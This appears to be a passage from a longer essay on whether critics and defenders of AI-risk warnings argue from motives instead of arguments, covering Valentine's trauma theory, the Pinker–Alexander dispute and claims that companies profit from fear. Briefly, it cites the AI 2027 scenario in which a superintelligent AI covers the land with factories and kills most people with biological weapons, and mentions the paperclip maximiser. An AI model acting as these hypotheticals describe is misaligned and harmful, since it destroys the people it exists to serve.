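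Yudkowsky argues that if you fully know the arguments for a claim, learning that an expert believes it doesn't change how likely it is to be true. He compares this to a sprinkler that runs for 10 percent of the night. When it is running, there is a 90 percent chance that the pavement is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance is 9 percent. But once you know that the sprinkler is on, learning that it is night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. Similarly, the truth of a claim produces good arguments for it, and those arguments persuade experts. Yudkowsky writes this as P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

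He admits that this is an ideal. Good authorities are more likely to know about evidence against a claim, and readers can't discover that evidence just by checking what the authorities present. Authorities may also judge a step in the reasoning by intuitions that took thirty years to develop. In a comment, he says that readers should choose an authority on global warming, for example, because so many observations bear on it that they would do worse by checking the evidence themselves. Another commenter objects that people often give only a small fraction of the arguments that persuaded them. A third, writing in 2024, adds that popular cranks win over audiences who wrongly think they can follow the technical arguments. These are serious problems for readers of a book about superintelligence, who may understand every sentence without knowing what an expert would say is missing.

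*The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), also by Yudkowsky, makes the same distinction. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but experiments have since confirmed it so thoroughly that the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky warns readers not to expect good information about a technical question from psychoanalysing the people involved, and says of technical arguments that "they get priority". When the evidence is less clear, he says, you do need to consider where an idea came from, and to distrust people with bad motives unless they can offer arguments that don't depend on their own authority. The evidence about AI risk is much less clear than the evidence about benzene, so his rule leaves some room for the critics' questions.

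An argument's source can matter even when you have checked the argument and found no mistake, because someone may have selected it from many. Suppose a drug trial has an 80 percent chance of a good result if the drug works and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. A good result is then 16 times likelier if the drug works, so it would raise your estimate that the drug works from 10 percent to 64 percent. But suppose the company ran 20 trials and published only the best. Even a useless drug would have a 64 percent chance of at least one good result, and a working drug would be almost certain to have one. The published result is then only about 1.6 times likelier if the drug works, and should raise your estimate from 10 percent to just 15 percent.

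Nobody in this example has to lie or reason badly. Ballantyne notes that a juror may likewise discount an expert witness because a lawyer chose the witness, without thinking that the witness is psychologically biased. Advocates on both sides of the AI dispute choose their examples too, and a reader who suspects this should look for what they left out. Replies from the advocates' opponents will help the reader find it far more than a theory about the advocates' personalities.

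### The trauma theory

The most ambitious psychological account of belief in AI risk came from a member of the rationalist community, Valentine, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012 and left in 2018. The center ran workshops on clear thinking. Valentine later described having used fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". Alexander most values bias arguments like this one, which people make about themselves. In June 2025 Valentine extended the argument to other people in the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028*.

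In the post, Valentine asks readers to suppose that many very clever people suffered some trauma before they could talk, such as having a mother who wouldn't hold them. The hurt infant inside the adult still wants comfort, but can "cry" only by making the whole world look horrifying and getting other people to see it that way. When such people meet, they confirm one another's horror, which feels a little like comfort but doesn't provide it, so they become more alarmed. Valentine compares the result to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise for ever. If the theory is right, talk of doom will keep getting more desperate whatever AI does.

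In the post, Valentine concedes that there is a real concern about AI with "some sound logic" behind it, that people can project fear onto real problems, and that the trauma theory may be wrong. Valentine had even preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the comments, Valentine put the chance that AI risk was only projection close to zero, but not at zero. Valentine proposed carrying on for now and reconsidering in January 2028 if the situation felt much the same.

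Even so, a commenter who agreed with much of the post found the trauma theory "too much like Bulverism for my taste". Valentine denied this, saying that the aim was to agree on signs that would show whether the theory was right. Another commenter asked how the theory could apply to people outside LessWrong who had reached the same conclusion about AI. This commenter also thought the theory came close to gaslighting, because it implied that people's trauma prevented them from judging their own arguments. A third said that the danger of building a superintelligence without reliable control did not depend on whether the leading researchers "were held as a baby".

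The charge of Bulverism is only partly fair. Valentine doesn't assume that AI risk is false, which is the step that defines the error. But the post says that the danger is probably less dire than it always seems, and the trauma theory can't establish that. The post's other support for this claim is a list of earlier alarms that Valentine's parents remembered, including unbreathable air and the Y2K computer bug. That argument is about past predictions, so its strength doesn't depend on whether people at LessWrong had unhappy childhoods.

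Valentine and a commenter discussed whether good arguments could answer the theory. Valentine described two possible worlds, one in which we are heading for an AI catastrophe and one in which frightened people are projecting their terror onto the world. Even a sound argument for doom, Valentine said, would not tell you which world you were in. The commenter replied that the two were not alternatives, because people could be both terrified and doomed, or neither. Terror might make some arguments useless as evidence, but, as with the return to 10 percent, you would still need an estimate of the danger without them.

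Valentine's better point was that frightened people may think they have checked an argument when they haven't. Yudkowsky's rule doesn't help someone who can't tell whether they have followed it. But the obvious remedy is for calmer people to check the argument, and if they find it sound, the first group's fear no longer matters.

Some readers found the explanation useful. One proposed testing it by comparing how much attention different subjects get. This commenter considered forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive emotionally gripping but less important for strategy, and research into how AI systems work internally important but less gripping. Too much interest in forecasts would support the trauma theory, while strong interest in technical research would count against it. The commenter guessed that the theory was basically right about a majority of people in AI safety and basically wrong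 about the rest. Another thought it more likely that believing in doom gives people an excuse to neglect overdue bills and dirty dishes. On the LessWrong copy of the post, someone described an acquaintance who had planned to work on AI safety, took on far too much, and had a complete breakdown. That is a good reason to care about the community's mental health, whether or not its beliefs about AI are correct.

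Another commenter suggested using PANAS, a standard psychological questionnaire, to measure whether people's moods worsened after they became convinced of AI risk. This could turn a guess into the sort of measured bias that Alexander accepts, but the results would be hard to interpret, since learning that everyone might die would upset a healthy person too. The commenter also proposed checking whether people stopped believing in AI risk once their mood improved for some unrelated reason, which would be stronger evidence of bias. One reader offered themselves as a counterexample, claiming to be more traumatised than most people on the forum yet expecting powerful AI much later than they did.

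A simpler problem with Valentine's deadline is that most people one commenter knew with fairly short forecasts expected powerful AI between about 2032 and 2037, so a quiet start to 2028 would hardly count against those forecasts. Another commenter noted that a delay would be little evidence of how dangerous such a system would be when it arrived. Valentine admitted being unaware that the forecasts were so late.

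### A community that asks for trust

Duncan makes a different case for looking at the people, arguing that the rationalists' history matters because their alumni now want the public to trust them on AI. In the essay of 16 September 2026, Duncan says these alumni staff the AI companies, the safety institutes and the charities that decide what "AI safety" means. The history includes psychological workshops that former participants call coercive, and a splinter sect whose members have been linked to six deaths. Duncan also describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told nearly 500 people he didn't think humanity would make it.

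Some of this is relevant to decisions such as who should inspect AI companies. A government making that choice should want to know whether the candidates come from institutions that mistreated people or overlooked abuse. It would ask the same of candidates for any position of power, and the answer wouldn't depend on whether AI was dangerous. But Duncan goes further and says that we need to understand the people giving the warning "to realistically evaluate the gravity" of it. That is true for readers who have only the rationalists' word to go on, but the workshops and the sect are irrelevant for readers who can assess the arguments.

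Even for readers who rely on testimony, the scandals matter less than Duncan's description of a single social scene where friendships, funding and love affairs overlap. Suppose again that you start by giving a warning a 10 percent chance of being correct, and that each believer is six times as likely to believe a correct warning as a wrong one. One believer would raise your estimate to 40 percent, and a second who reached the same view independently would raise it to 80. If the second copied the first, you should stay at 40. A hundred friends who learned their views from the same essays may provide only as much evidence as a few independent witnesses.

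A reader who worries about this can look for people outside the scene, which is the remedy Alexander recommends for bias. The 2024 survey of AI researchers includes such people, because respondents qualified by presenting conference papers, regardless of their social ties. They have their own biases, and some may have read the same essays, but a theory about one group of friends doesn't easily explain why so many of them take the danger seriously.

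Duncan also reports that one of the witnesses, Coxon, left Anthropic two months before a grant of company shares was due, and so gave them up. Someone who was only after money would be unlikely to do that, so it is good evidence that Coxon was sincere. It is much weaker evidence that Coxon was right, because sincere people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

How someone reasoned about similar questions in the past is a more useful guide to whether their forecasts deserve trust. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines past reasoning about a "fast take-off", in which AI would advance rapidly from modest abilities to vastly superhuman ones. The post argues that nobody should have been very confident of this in the early or mid-2000s, because the arguments had significant gaps and their proponents had not addressed many possible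 objections. Yudkowsky's defenders can dispute that by going back to the old arguments, but they could not dispute a claim about his childhood that way.

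## Do the two sides keep to the rule themselves?

Both sides sometimes follow Lewis's rule and sometimes break it. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander and Pinker argued at length about whether AI is dangerous, while also quarrelling over whether Pinker had insulted the people who think so. Alexander also used evidence to answer the charge that AI companies spread alarm for profit. He follows the rule less well when he explains why other people are sceptical, though he has twice admitted to coming close to Bulverism.

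### Pinker and Alexander

Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, expressed doubts about AI risk in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In 2022 he and Alexander joined an email discussion about whether larger versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, would one day do all the intellectual work that humans do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the discussion in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. Aaronson recalls that GPT-3's blunders impressed Pinker more, while its abilities impressed Aaronson and Alexander more. They could test that disagreement by waiting for the next model.

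By March 2023 Pinker was also commenting on the group. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he says that people who worry about AI share both members and a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The remark about members is only about who they are, but the habit, starting from a few assumptions and continually adding doubtful ones, is a fault in reasoning. This criticism deserves an answer, because a long chain can be unlikely even when each step looks likely. If a forecast needs five independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance, all five will hold only about 33 percent of the time. Believers can reply that there are several routes to disaster, so the failure of one chain doesn't rule out the others.

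On 20 September 2026, twelve days after Coxon resigned, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, telling him, "you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous." In a second post that day, he accused Pinker of making or boosting claims that believers fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, that they are paranoid, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room. Pinker (2026) quotes both posts in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*.

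The remark about men is close to what Bulver's mother says to his father, and anyone who offered it as a reply to the arguments for AI risk was committing Bulverism. Calling people "paranoid" explains their belief by their temperament. People's lifestyles might matter if you are taking their word, but not if you are checking their argument. Calling the belief "preposterous" judges the belief itself, so it only needs a reason to support it. Alexander's summary also doesn't separate what Pinker wrote from what he shared. People who share a crude remark are responsible for spreading it, but they may not agree with all of it.

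Pinker replied on 26 September. He apologised for any unintended offence, complained that Alexander was taking criticism of ideas personally, and said he had never called Alexander names. This denial is narrower than the charge, because someone can insult a group, or pass on an insult, without naming Alexander. Pinker stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doom scenarios. His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material.

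Pinker declined to debate because he thinks such events reward quick put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one debate, about whether humankind's best days lie ahead. Malcolm Gladwell, on the other side, opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate, but Pinker's side won. Instead of debating again, Pinker set out four arguments against the doom scenarios and invited Alexander to answer them.

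Alexander did so on 6 October. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had wanted one for the satisfaction of reading Pinker's own words back to him on a stage. He also called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". But he addressed the four arguments before Pinker's honour, which is the order Lewis wanted. The charge is about how Pinker behaved, so it could be fair even if AI is harmless.

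Pinker's first argument is that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity of power, which rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and ends in omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander answers that he needs only the everyday sense of "intelligence". GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human beings. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that this will happen just below the human level. He adds that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that Pinker himself has written about. Researchers have found something similar in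 rats and primates. Alexander sees it in AI too, since the models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training.

Alexander then goes through Pinker's past predictions. GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker again doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. By now, Alexander writes, "I feel like you're just being stubborn."

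That is a psychological explanation, but Lewis would have allowed it, because Alexander first showed that the predictions had failed. The failed predictions show that Pinker underestimated how much AI would improve, but not that he is wrong about the danger. His point about observation is also still worth discussing, because a machine cleverer than any person would have to run experiments to learn facts that nobody has recorded, and some experiments are slow. Pinker and Alexander could argue about how much this would limit the machine without mentioning each other's character.

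Pinker's longest reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), came out on 23 November. He heads the first part "Really? Really?", the question Alexander had wanted to ask him on stage. Pinker asks it of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories, finds that people are in the way, and kills almost all of them with biological weapons. Pinker notes that the forecasters called 2027 the most likely year when they published, and that it was only about six weeks away. But an uneventful 2027 would not refute them, because the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030 and, as he mentions, their median dates were later than 2027.

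Pinker also reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at one in five and at one in three. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a commentary written as if by Rand, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". This comes close to Bulverism because it treats an estimate as a feeling. The complaint would be fair if Alexander could not explain how he reached the figures, since Pinker would then be pointing to a missing calculation. But both figures are openly rough, and a rough estimate can still be useful.

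Robbins thinks the two men agree more than they admit. Both consider AI dangerous, and both want governments to regulate it but not ban it. By late November the dispute had largely returned to the arguments. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduced a podcast episode with Pinker by asking three questions that a believer in AI risk could also ask: whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the odds of extinction come from.

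### Do the companies profit from fear?

The charge about motives was still popular in October. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect on 7 October, Ball describes the threat of extinction as a story that the industry imposed on everyone else. Ball says the technology companies have promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so successfully that they now seem to believe it. Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and writes that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" rather than the probabilities. Ball therefore puts the origin of the belief ahead of its truth. The history Ball gives also makes the charge harder to sustain, because it includes warnings from Bostrom, a philosopher, and Hawking, a physicist, neither of whom was selling AI.

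A week later Alexander replied to accusations of this kind in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He discusses three supposed motives, which are to create hype, to bring in regulation that hurts rivals, and to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. He calls all three stories "clearly false". He argues that independent experts are just as worried, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be stupid. This is still meta-debate, but the critics had raised the question of motives, and Alexander answers with facts that people can check.

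Alexander's evidence about independent experts begins with the 2024 survey. He says most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation. A majority took the danger seriously, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. If people feared AI only because they profited from the fear, academics with nothing to sell would have no reason to fear it.

But the figures Alexander quotes are for all respondents together. To show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, he would have to compare the academics' answers with those of company researchers. The 72 percent may also include people who want more safety research because they worry about ordinary failures. His claim that the numbers would probably be higher now is a guess.

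Alexander then turns to the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both began campaigning about the danger in 2023, and he says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is true of Hinton only after he resigned from Google that year. Ball reports that he left to speak more freely about the dangers. He therefore belongs in Alexander's next group, people who worked for AI companies and left to warn about them. Giving up the job is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't make him an outsider to the industry.

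Alexander names several others who left. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit, and later put the odds of doom soon after human-level AI at 50/50. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. These cases show that some experts warn about AI even when doing so is against their financial interest. They don't show how common such worry is among former employees, because Alexander chose people who spoke out after leaving, and those who left without fears would have had no reason to.

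His evidence about company leaders is stronger. He cites a 62-page record of a discussion about superintelligence on 27 October 2013 between Yudkowsky, several others and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry, so he had no AI company to promote. Commercial interest may affect how often he repeats the warning now, but it doesn't explain how he came to believe it.

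The same record shows Amodei working through the subject with Yudkowsky, so their opinions are not wholly independent and Amodei's is weaker as separate evidence. It helps Alexander answer the accusation of greed but does not reduce the worry about a single social circle.

Alexander also describes Amodei's time at OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander tells the story to show that Amodei meant what he said. It also suggests that people who run the same company can have different motives, so a critic would have to examine each person's motives separately.

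In this defence Alexander describes Amodei as "anxious to the point of paranoia" about releasing OpenAI's work. Less than a month earlier, he had objected to Pinker calling believers paranoid. Alexander isn't using the description to dismiss Amodei's view, so it isn't Bulverism. But a critic who has to stop explaining Amodei's view by greed can explain it by anxiety instead, and cite Alexander.

Even if Alexander is right about everyone's motives, he has shown only that the experts mean what they say, not that they are right. He doesn't claim otherwise, and he says many other debates about AI are much harder to resolve.

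Defenders of the warnings sometimes raise motives too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) notes that critics of the warnings tell people to follow the money, then follows the money behind the backlash. According to Johnston, industry insiders and political groups are promoting the backlash and have impure reasons for wanting AI to stay unregulated. Johnston accepts that well-funded groups are also spreading the message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. It is reasonable to investigate who promotes an opinion, especially for politicians the campaign is trying to persuade. But if funding doesn't make the warnings false, it doesn't make the critics wrong either.

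### How Alexander explains sceptics

Alexander has often explained other people's doubts, most generally in his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post about rules of thumb that almost always work. He gives three possible reasons why experts might secretly rely on such a rule, each with a "maybe". They may be "stupid and lazy". They may fear embarrassment, since missing something that a rock would have got right is more humiliating than missing something nobody foresaw. Or the process that promotes experts may favour those who never raise false alarms, because false alarms are much more common than missed disasters. The last reason could apply even to honest, hard-working experts, since they would face the same selection.

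In the parables, Alexander establishes the experts' error by making the volcano erupt, and only then explains it. But he names no real expert and gives no real case of one pretending to have examined a danger, so he is guessing why experts would do something he hasn't shown they do. The "maybe" makes his guesses much milder than a diagnosis of a particular opponent, but a reader could easily apply them to anyone who doubts AI risk.

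At the end of the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander turns to people who make fun of rationalists for thinking so hard about obvious questions. He tells readers to check how these people make their decisions, and predicts that 99.9 percent of the time they will be using one of the post's rules. The advice to check is good and fits Lewis's rule. The figure is a joke about the rest of the post, but it has the fault the post describes, because anyone who believed it would soon stop checking and miss the few critics whom Alexander says you can learn from.

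Alexander was harsher about one writer in an older post on Slate Star Codex. The writer had criticised futurology and listed technologies that supposedly only white men could want, including medical breakthroughs that improve people's quality of life. Alexander points out that someone in chronic pain who hasn't left the house for years might want them too. He then suggests that the slip would make sense if the writer cared about futurology only as a way of sending "the right class signals". He does show an error before explaining it, but the error is one item in a list, and carelessness would explain it just as well as his theory about the writer's whole attitude to the subject. The writer had judged technologies by who wants them, and Alexander does something similar when he speculates about the writer's motives.

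Alexander mentions Bulverism by name in two posts from 2022, and *Bulverism*, an index of his blog, reproduces both passages. The first, from 4 August, is about Neom, a $500 billion Saudi project that he thinks is absurd. He advises readers to ask why a belief has come to their attention. If you decide for no reason to consider whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, you can dismiss the idea at once. Neom is worth considering only because the Saudi government says it is possible. To dismiss it, he therefore has to explain why a government would waste so much money, and he says that the king is a megalomaniac and that people are afraid to disagree with him.

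Alexander admits that this is "pretty much the same thing as Bulverism and bias arguments", which he hates, but says that there is no better way. He is too hard on himself in one respect, because the explanation only removes the government's word as a reason to believe in the project, and that is legitimate if the facts about the king and his advisers are right. But the passage gives no other reason to think the project would fail, such as its engineering or its cost, so his judgment that it would fail rests entirely on his first impression that it is absurd.

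Pinker could treat AI risk the same way. He finds the scenarios preposterous, so he might say that they deserve a hearing only because experts believe them, and then attribute the experts' belief to anxiety. Alexander could dispute the facts but not the method. He could say that everyone around a king may be too afraid to speak, while researchers at many universities and companies are free to disagree about AI and often do. He could also point to the published arguments for AI risk, which someone would still have to answer even after explaining away every expert's belief.

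The second passage in *Bulverism*, from 31 October, is about jhanas, states of deep absorption that some meditators describe as intensely pleasant. A few people had been speculating about why others were so reluctant to believe in them. Alexander says he usually hates such speculation, but one explanation fitted some of his own earlier reluctance, so he would "signal-boost it anyway", with embarrassment. He was following his own advice from 2019 when he applied the explanation to himself, but he could learn little from it about other sceptics, who may have doubted because they had seen no good evidence. Four years later he accused Pinker of boosting other people's explanations of why believers fear AI. The remarks he complained of were much nastier, but in both cases someone should have shown that the sceptics or believers were wrong before anyone passed on explanations of why they thought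 as they did.
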